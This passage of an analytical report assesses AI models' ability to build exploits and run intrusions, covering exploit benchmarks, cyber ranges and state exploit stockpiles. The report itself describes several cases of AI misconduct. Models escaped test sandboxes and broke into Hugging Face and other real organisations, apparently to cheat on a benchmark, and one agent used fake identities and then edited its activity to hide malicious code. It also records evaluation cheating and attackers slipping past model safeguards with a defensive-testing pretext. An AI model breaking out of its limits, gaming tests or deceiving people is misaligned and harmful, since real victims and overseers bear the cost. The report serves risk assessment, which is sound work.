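An exploit also has to work on the software version the target runs. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a different version or configuration of the Linux kernel can force an attacker to change strategy. The NSA's Cisco exploit, for example, failed on a newer firewall in the laboratory, only crashing it.

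### Anthropic's experiments with Mythos Preview

Anthropic first compared its models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs web pages' code. The models had to turn these flaws into exploits against the engine running outside the browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of running its own code.

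The 181 successes included repeated exploits and depended heavily on two easy flaws, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published with the model. Without those flaws, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in only 4.4% of attempts, though it made at least partial progress in 85.2%. Opus 4.6 had almost no full successes without them, so the gap between the models is real, but on the harder flaws Mythos Preview usually stopped before it could run code.

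The previous section's test on about 7,000 entry points also measured exploitation, because its top grade, 5, required full control over which instructions the program runs next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached grade 3 once and got no higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs. That is about one success in 700 runs, but nobody had told the model where to look.

#### FreeBSD and Linux

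The most complete published example is an exploit for FreeBSD, an open-source operating system often used on servers. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities and write exploits for what it found. It worked through hundreds of files over several hours without further human help, and produced a working exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in a file-sharing service. An attacker who could reach the service over the internet could use the exploit to take full control of the server without a password. This exploit resembles EternalBlue more than any other published AI exploit does.

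The target was unusually easy to exploit, however. The compiler had not put a canary in the vulnerable code, and FreeBSD does not randomise where it loads its kernel. The model still had to solve some problems, such as splitting an attack too long for one request across six. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

On Linux, which has more layers of defence, the model found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but in several thousand scans it did not turn any of them into a remote exploit. Its exploits worked only when the attacker already had an account on the machine. In nearly a dozen such cases, it chained two to four flaws to gain full control. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits from October also start from an ordinary account, so they greatly increase the number of exploits but do not change the result for remote attacks.

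#### Browsers

Mythos Preview also exploited flaws in every major browser. For several browsers, it found the necessary flaws and combined them without help. Researchers then worked with the model to extend one of these exploits so that a web page could write to the operating system's kernel when somebody visited it. Exploit brokers pay millions for exploits close to this one. Anthropic withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched.

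Professional penetration testers told Anthropic that they would have needed weeks to write some of the exploits the model wrote in hours. Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model for remote exploits in the evening and had a working one the next morning. These anecdotes suggest that writing exploits now takes much less expertise, but they don't show how often such overnight attempts failed.

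### Two tests with known flaws

Outside researchers soon published two benchmarks hard enough to separate the best models. Both use known vulnerabilities, so they measure only exploit building.

#### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, together with the patch for each. They left V8's standard defences on. They broke exploitation down into 16 capabilities in five tiers:

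1. Reach the flawed code.
2. Trigger the flaw.
3. Read and write memory inside the sandbox that V8 builds around web pages' data.
4. Read and write memory outside that sandbox.
5. Take control of the program and run chosen code.

A program checks each capability. To test memory reading, for example, it places a random number in memory and sees whether the exploit returns it.

Nearly every model could reach the flawed code, and many could trigger the flaw, but most of them could not get past V8's sandbox. In the main test, Mythos Preview used 18 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while the eight publicly available models did so with none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with one flaw when run in the company's own coding tool. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 21 flaws for Mythos Preview across the main test and a second version,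 in which automatic messages encouraged models to continue or to finish up.

A run of Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. At three runs per flaw, and counting the failures, each of the 18 flaws it exploited cost about $1,400. That is less than the $10,000 bounty Google pays to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a flaw. But controlling V8 gives an attacker control of only one browser tab, so taking over the whole computer still requires the rest of the exploit chain.

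#### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues used 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Each model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then had two hours to run code that could read a secret it had no permission to see. The researchers switched off the standard defences for the main test, then repeated the successful cases with them on.

| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
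|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Ordinary defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. The results with these defences on are the better guide to attacks on current computers and phones, though the results with them off are more relevant to old or cheap devices that lack them.

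The totals probably understate what the models could do. Each model had one attempt per flaw, and in a longer test Mythos Preview was still solving new cases after two hours. Some of the flaws cannot lead to code execution. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of them can lead to it when the defences are off. Mythos Preview also captured the secret in 69 cases by exploiting a different flaw from the one assigned, which did not count towards its total.

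Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on both benchmarks itself, although the ExploitBench team verified the transcripts. Wang and colleagues report that the model received an extra file of instructions on ExploitGym, while Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym may therefore be partly due to the set-up, and GPT-5.5 was ahead on kernel flaws.

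### How far ahead of the trend was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single scale, the Cyber-ECI, to compare models tested on different benchmarks. It then fitted a straight line to the progress in scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored as high as the line predicted for a model released about seven months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months.

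Much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, simulated networks and a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. On many older tests, both models scored near the maximum. Some early comparisons also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which helps explain why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5.

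The index is good evidence of a jump, but the wide interval leaves the size of the jump uncertain. The index also measures more than exploit building, since it includes simulated networks and one test of defensive skills. A lead of seven months is short. If the earlier trend had continued, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level by about November 2026.

### How quickly can AI exploit a patch?

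Attackers can compare a program's code before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then write an N-day exploit for that flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do by themselves.

#### Firefox

The first experiment used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models received the changed code and test builds from before and after each fix, but no description of the flaw. They first had to write an input that crashed only the old build. In a separate stage, they had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file the engine could not normally reach. They had three attempts at each stage.

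Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the flaws and exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. Mozilla publishes its fixes in the source code before it ships them to users. The median gap for these patches was 19 days, so an attacker with the model could have had an exploit weeks before most users could get the update.

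#### Windows

The second experiment used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft patched in early 2026. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models worked from the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a comparison of the vulnerable and patched versions, and Microsoft's short public notice. They could test their work on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version.

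Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, for about $2,200. It turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, for another $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed one. All 21 flaws required the attacker to already have access to the machine, so the study did not test remote attacks on Windows.

An earlier experiment by Carlini and colleagues had a similar result for Linux. Mythos Preview picked 40 flaws that looked exploitable from a list of 100 known kernel flaws, and built local exploits for more than half of the 40. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that one of these exploit chains took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

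#### How much time does this save?

Xiao and colleagues contrast these hours with the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry, but the attackers didn't need that time to write an exploit because they used the NSA's leaked one. They also cite a fairer comparison, a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. By that measure, the model still cut weeks to hours when it succeeded.

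For an intelligence agency, the saving matters most against targets that install updates late. At $2,000 per exploit, an agency could afford to have exploits ready for many more products than it could with human researchers. It would still need to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues did not test these steps.

### What can newer models do?

GPT-6 Astra has the strongest published results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, four months after Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the same flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen solutions during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this test, compared with 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

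The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't prove that the model had memorised answers, because researchers knew or strongly suspected that the original flaws were exploitable, and some of the new ones may not be. But 39% is the safer estimate of how the model would do on a flaw it has never seen. During the test, the model also discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit chain.

OpenAI also had experts assess the model against a hardened browser and operating system. The model combined previously unknown flaws into an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed its "Critical" threshold, which the company defines partly as the ability to build zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems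 without human intervention. The published account does not name the browser or operating system or give the number of attempts.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, or about 380 of the 898 flaws. If only about two thirds of the flaws are exploitable, that is more than half of the exploitable ones. The seven models that Wang and colleagues tested had solved 239 between them, even with some six-hour runs. OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI obtained its scores without the restrictions that stop ordinary users from creating exploits, and before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

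Claude seems to have improved more gradually at building exploits since April. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better at this than Mythos Preview, and in September it reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cyber tests. The main published result for Mythos 5.2 concerns finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 was roughly level with Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for everyday work, on the company's other cyber evaluations.

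Google's current standing is harder to judge because both benchmark papers predate Gemini 4. The newest Google model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 12 of the 898 ExploitGym flaws, none of them with defences on, and never escaped V8's sandbox.

### How do AI exploits compare with the leaked tools?

The leaked tools attacked four main kinds of target. Public AI results match some of them much better than others.

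| Leaked tools | Closest public AI result | Results with details withheld | Not shown in public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Windows exploits, such as EternalBlue | Remote control of FreeBSD; eight local exploits from Windows patches | Exploits for other major operating systems; remote crashes of closed-source servers | Remote control of a supported Windows version without a login |
| Firewall exploits, such as those for Cisco devices | FreeBSD again, as another system that accepts traffic from strangers | Unknown | An exploit for a commercial firewall that works across several versions |
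| Phone chains, such as the CIA's iPhone exploits and Coruna | Control of V8, and browser chains that reach the operating system | Firmware flaws that give full control of some smartphones | A complete remote chain against an up-to-date iPhone or Android phone |
| Embedded devices, such as routers and televisions | ExploitGym results with defences off | Unknown, apart from phone firmware | Exploits on the physical devices |

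The most valuable missing evidence is about phones. ExploitGym did not include iOS or Android. V8 runs in Chrome on Android, and Android uses the Linux kernel, so a model that can exploit both has much of what an Android exploit chain requires. But an app or browser tab on a phone has fewer permissions than the Linux account from which OpenAI's agents started, so it may not be able to reach the same flaws. No published AI result comes close to any of Coruna's five complete iPhone exploit chains.

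Embedded devices may be the easiest class for AI to exploit, though the evidence is thin. Many lack modern defences, and their owners update them slowly, if at all. The difficulty is mostly practical, because someone has to extract the software from the device and give the agent a way to run it and see when it fails. An agency with a laboratory can do that, as in the shipbuilder example, and the same applies to firewalls.

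#### Software without source code

Most of the leaked tools targeted closed-source products, while most of the AI evidence comes from open-source ones. The Windows experiment suggests that this difference matters less than one might expect. Mythos Preview exploited eight of 21 flaws in Windows and eight of 18 in Firefox. But the flaws were of different kinds, and the Windows patches showed the model where to look, so comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of not having the source code.

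Better reverse engineering should narrow the gap further. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct programs' source code, search it for flaws, and check each flaw against the original program. They found exploitable flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, but outsiders have only hashes for some of them.

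#### Reliability

A benchmark's success rate measures how often a model builds an exploit, but an operator cares about how often the finished exploit works. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one try, which makes stability critical for exploits that people buy and sell.

ExploitBench includes a limited test of stability. A capability counts only if it works three times in a row, with a different memory layout each time. An exploit that works nine times in ten would pass this test 73% of the time, and the model can resubmit after a failure. So the benchmark can't distinguish a fairly reliable exploit from one reliable enough for an agency to risk using on an important target.

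One case does suggest that AI can write exploits of professional quality. The publicly known exploits for a V8 flaw from 2023 depended on chance, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed the same approach but dismissed it as too complex.

The tests also use one exact version of each target, while a state's tool may have to work on many. AI agents could plausibly do much of the adaptation, since they can test every change on a copy of each version, but none of these experiments measured this.

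#### Stealth

The graders in these experiments check only whether an exploit gained control, not how easily a defender could detect it. The FreeBSD exploit, for example, adds the attacker's login key to a file on the server, where an administrator could find it. DoublePulsar, by contrast, ran only in memory. A model asked to leave fewer traces might well do so, but it would need to know which security products the target runs and what they record. An agency that has spent years inside similar networks already has much of that information.

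## Can AI carry out an intrusion on its own?

An exploit usually gets an intruder only as far as the first machine. In simulated networks during 2026, the best models also did much of the work that comes after that. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into real organisations. None of this evidence covers the months or years of hidden access that states value most.

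### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network as having about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must scout the network, exploit weak points, steal passwords, move between machines and take a program apart to see how it works. AISI divides the route into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

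*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard agent that uses the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. That is far more than a model can take in at once, so the agent summarizes its earlier work as it goes.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole route. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the route in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Each had only ten attempts, so some of the difference could be luck.

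Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so we can't conclude much from that failure about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. This is the best public evidence that a model can reach industrial controls without help. But the testers designed the plant, and a saboteur would have to learn how a particular real one works.

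A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the range, though GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps before it stalled. AISI gives no price for Mythos Preview. If its runs cost ten times as much as those with Opus, a success rate of six in ten would put the cost of a completed attack at about $1,400. Larger token budgets would probably help, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

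GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring their use. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. It considers the cyber range results weaker evidence for this estimate than its larger set of short tasks.

Those short tasks also show how quickly models are improving. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than this trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks estimated to take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the set can no longer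 measure where the best models start to fail.

### What changes when somebody is watching?

One wrong action can end a live operation, which Heelan considered the main difficulty of such work. AISI's ranges do not reproduce this difficulty. AISI acknowledges that they have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. An agent can therefore scan every machine, guess passwords, crash a service and start again.

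Even a small chance of detection at each step could stop many intrusions. If an agent could perform all 32 steps perfectly, but defenders had a 2% chance of noticing and removing it at each step, it would finish about 52% of the time. With a 5% chance per step, it would finish only 19% of the time. Nobody has published real values for these chances, and they would vary greatly between a neglected network and a well-run one.

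The error could also go the other way. An agent has no reason to be quiet on a range that doesn't penalize noise, so the results don't show how it would behave if alerts counted against it. It might choose slower, less visible methods, and succeed less often or use more tokens.

The ranges are also easier than real networks because the testers planted the weaknesses and made sure they formed a route to the goal. A real network may have no such route, or the agent may spend most of its effort on dead ends. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a recorded success does not necessarily mean that the model followed the intended route. A shortcut would help a real attacker only if it existed outside the test.

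In May AISI said it was adding active defences to its ranges. As of 25 November it had announced no results from a defended range on its blog, so its published figures for complete attacks still come from networks without active defences.

Attackers can practise against some defences themselves. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a case from June 2026 that involved preparation for attacks rather than a break-in. Somebody had used AI to build a malware laboratory in which several agents looked for new attack techniques in security research, tried them against different security products in test environments, and reported the results. A person set the goal, and the agents did the repetitive testing.

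Such a laboratory lets an attacker work offline on part of the problem of staying hidden, and AI agents are strongest at offline work. An attacker who owns the same security product as the target can automatically check whether malware sets it off. But the attacker can't reproduce the target's security staff in a laboratory, or learn there what normal traffic looks like on the target's network.

### When tests reached real companies

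The clearest public case of an AI system carrying out an entire intrusion was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped by exploiting a zero-day and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

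Hugging Face thinks the agent was trying to cheat on the benchmark. In its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent inferred that the company might host the benchmark's solutions and set out to steal them. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target or directed the agent's steps.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were responsible, reports that the agent got in with a malicious dataset that caused one of the company's servers to run its code. It then gained deeper control of the machine, collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It worked from many short-lived computing environments and kept moving the channel it used to send commands. It reached a limited set of internal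 datasets and several credentials.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. It could keep trying after thousands of failures because nobody removed it until after the weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring eventually detected the intrusion, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

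The intrusion fits the definition of autonomous offensive capability, with data theft as the effect. It shows that an agent can do this on a live network with security staff and working monitoring. But the agent was noisy, and an intelligence agency that lost its access after a few days would normally consider the operation a failure.

#### The Claude incidents

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. In the exercises, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In a follow-up, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026.

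The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and well-known types of website flaws. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one it could enter. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

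Mythos 5 took a less direct route. It published a malicious package in the main public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials stolen from that scanner to get into the company's database. To open the account it needed for the attack, it first tried to get money for a phone number, and when that failed, it found a free email provider. Nobody had written a plan that covered these obstacles, so the case illustrates how an agent differs from a script.

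By the time Anthropic published its report, it had made contact with two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Weak monitoring explains this better than stealth does, because Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models did not spend months in these networks.

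The incidents are strong evidence that current agents can break into poorly defended organisations without human direction, but weaker evidence of what they could do for an intelligence agency. The model that scanned 9,000 targets could break into whichever was easiest. That would suit a criminal better than an agency, which usually needs access to a particular target.

#### Agents that tried to deceive people

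AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models, which were deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. AISI noticed because the agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and the unusual traffic set off an alert.

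This case is rare evidence about concealment, because the agent tried to cover its tracks without anyone telling it to. An attentive volunteer and an ordinary security alert were still enough to stop it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several other cases.

### What have attackers done with AI?

The accidents show what models can do without human direction. In the known attacks by spies and criminals, people have done more of the work themselves.

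#### The 2025 espionage campaign

The closest known case to an AI-run espionage operation is one Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. It scouted networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Most of the tools were standard ones that anyone can download.

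People chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its tasks. They got around its safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking pieces and telling the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. They also made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so a person had to check its results.

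The 80–90% figure measures the amount of work, not its importance. A person can choose a target in a few minutes, and that choice determines everything that follows. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let other companies check its account. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, still calls the case "a genuinely significant development" and one of the first of its kind.

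#### Single operators with commercial models

CSIS considers another case more typical. In 2025 and 2026, one capable operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. The models scouted hundreds of servers and helped revise exploits quickly, but the operator directed every stage. Claude Code refused at first. The operator got past its refusals and was attacking live systems within 40 minutes.

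The other case that GAO lists involved much less skill. In February 2026, somebody used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. The attacker got into several of them with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. AI let an unskilled attacker attempt many break-ins at once, and some succeeded because the victims' security was poor.

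#### Google's AI-developed zero-day

In May 2026 Google reported that hackers had used AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, in what it described as the first such case. According to the Atlantic Council, the flaw would have let them get past two-factor authentication, the extra login check after the password. The case is evidence about AI's ability to find flaws and build exploits, but it does not show that an agent can run an operation, because people intended to run the attack themselves.

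A way around the second login check is useful mainly to someone who already has the password, so this zero-day would have made stolen passwords more valuable rather than replacing them.

#### AI inside the malware

States have also put AI into their malware. The Russian group Fancy Bear used a program called LAMEHUG, which sends prompts to a model to help it scout a machine and collect information. People wrote the prompts in advance, so the program had much less freedom than an agent. CSIS cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that using the model did not make the malware noticeably more effective.

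#### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

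People at Cathedral picked the target, which makes the case more relevant to espionage than one in which an agent takes whatever it can find. Anthropic is also likely to be better defended than most companies. But the 12 hours measure only how quickly the agents got in, not how much the staff guided them or how long they could have stayed unnoticed.

#### The test on classified systems

The public knows very little about a June 2026 test on classified US systems, although it sounds like the strongest evidence. Senator Mark Warner relayed what the head of the NSA had said about it. The Associated Press and Reuters clarified that the AI had found flaws during an exercise.

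Finding a flaw in a system is an earlier step than breaking into it. An exercise also has the owner's permission, and the organisers may have provided access or information that a foreign attacker would lack. The NSA plausibly ran such tests, since *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same month on the agency's use of a frontier model. Without knowing the model's starting access, the defences it faced and the number of attempts, we can't conclude from the episode that AI can break into classified networks by itself.

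### Do stolen passwords still explain most intrusions?

Sceptics argue that attention to autonomous AI distracts from how attackers usually get in. CSIS cites figures showing that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that weaknesses in passwords and accounts played a significant part in almost 90% of one large security company's investigations. It concludes that AI mainly makes existing methods faster and cheaper, and that attacks run entirely by AI "remain largely aspirational".

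The figures are good evidence that attackers rarely need a new exploit, as Joyce said of large corporate networks in 2016, but weak evidence about whether AI can work alone. An agent can use a stolen password as easily as a person can, and most of the autonomous intrusions of 2026 depended on credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agent was running code at Hugging Face, it relied mostly on exposed credentials, and that only its speed and autonomy were new.

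If anything, the importance of passwords makes autonomous attacks easier. An agent would often fail if it had to invent an exploit for every machine, but once it finds an administrator's key in a configuration file, it can continue as a legitimate user would. The defences that CSIS and SANS recommend, such as limited permissions and short-lived credentials, should work against both people and agents.

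CSIS's claim about who is in control is better supported. Apart from the accidents, a person chose the target in every known case above, and in most cases a person also made decisions along the way. News coverage can make this less clear. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that researchers found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. Attackers have used AI at every stage, but this does not mean that one AI system has handled every stage of one attack.

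The accidents happened under unusual conditions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that models carry out complex operations better when developers remove the safeguards. Criminals don't normally have access to an unreleased model without safeguards. They can use an open-weight model, which has fewer protections but is probably some months behind the frontier. A state that trains its own models, or can compel a company to provide one, does not face this limit.

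### Which stages are automated in practice?

There is strong evidence that AI can carry out the early and middle parts of an intrusion on its own against weakly defended networks. The evidence weakens as targets get harder and operations get longer.

| Stage | Strongest public evidence | What nobody has shown publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | An agent scanned about 9,000 real targets by itself | An agent choosing a target for its intelligence value |
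| Getting in | Agents entered Hugging Face and several other organisations | Entry into a particular hard target without human direction |
| Stealing passwords and moving between machines | An agent crossed into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters | The same in a network whose defenders respond within minutes |
| Taking data | Claude copied real data in tests and sorted it in the 2025 campaign | Slow removal disguised as ordinary traffic |
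| Disrupting machinery | Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts | Any effect on a real industrial system |
| Staying hidden | Some victims did not notice intrusions until Anthropic told them | An agent keeping and using its access for months |

The last row shows the largest gap. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted less than five days, while Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years. No published range tests this kind of long-term access. Such a test would have to run for weeks, include defenders who change passwords, replace machines and investigate odd traffic, and reward the agent for staying unnoticed as well as for reaching the data.

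Cost is probably not the obstacle. AISI paid $85 for a full run with Opus, so an agent that did that much work every day would cost about $31,000 a year. An intrusion would take far less work than that, because a hidden intruder should do nothing most of the time. An ordinary implant can wait without any AI, and fixed rules like those of the NSA's TURBINE system can handle routine work, so the agent would have to act only when something unexpected happened.

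Judgement is likely to be the harder part. The models in these incidents kept trying new routes until something worked, and AISI thinks difficult tasks may push them toward riskier methods. That persistence helps an agent break in, but it could quickly expose one that is supposed to stay hidden. Better instructions or training might correct this, and the simulated commands at Hugging Face suggest models can already act cautiously.

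Public evidence would probably also be lacking if a state had succeeded, because an agent that stayed hidden would not appear in any report. The best-documented state operation is weak evidence against such a success. In that 2025 campaign, Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its lasting access to other teams for longer operations after Claude had collected the data.

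## Does AI discovery empty state stockpiles or refill them?

An agency loses a stockpiled exploit when somebody else finds the vulnerability and the software's maker fixes it. AI models now find so many vulnerabilities that agencies could lose exploits much faster, but agencies can also use the models to find new vulnerabilities. Measuring the change requires knowing how quickly agencies lost exploits when only people and fuzzers were searching.

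### How long did exploits last before AI?

The most detailed data come from one private group of exploit developers, known by the pseudonym BUSBY. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the think tank RAND, analysed 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for states, and states used many of its products, so its collection probably resembled part of a real stockpile.

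Ablon and Bogart measured an exploit's life from the day BUSBY found a vulnerability worth exploiting to the day an outsider made it public. They had the necessary information for 127 exploits, but many were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only those already made public would have given too low a figure. They therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial, and estimated an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter of the exploits became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

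The study's other well-known figure is that outsiders exposed 5.76% of the stockpile in a typical year, assuming BUSBY regularly discarded its dead exploits. That is lower than the average lifetime of 6.9 years implies, since about 13.5% of exploits would die each year at a constant rate. The gap probably arises because 5.76% is the figure for the median year and counts exploits of uncertain status, which the lifetime estimate leaves out. Quoting only the lower figure is likely to understate the decay.

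*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7%, among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The researchers counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if a second party independently reported it before the patch came out. Their first version gave higher rates for the browsers, but they corrected it after learning that Google's automatic testing had created many of the duplicate reports in Chrome's records.

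| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 exploits from one private group | More than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity |
| Software | Mostly closed-source, especially Microsoft's | Open-source |
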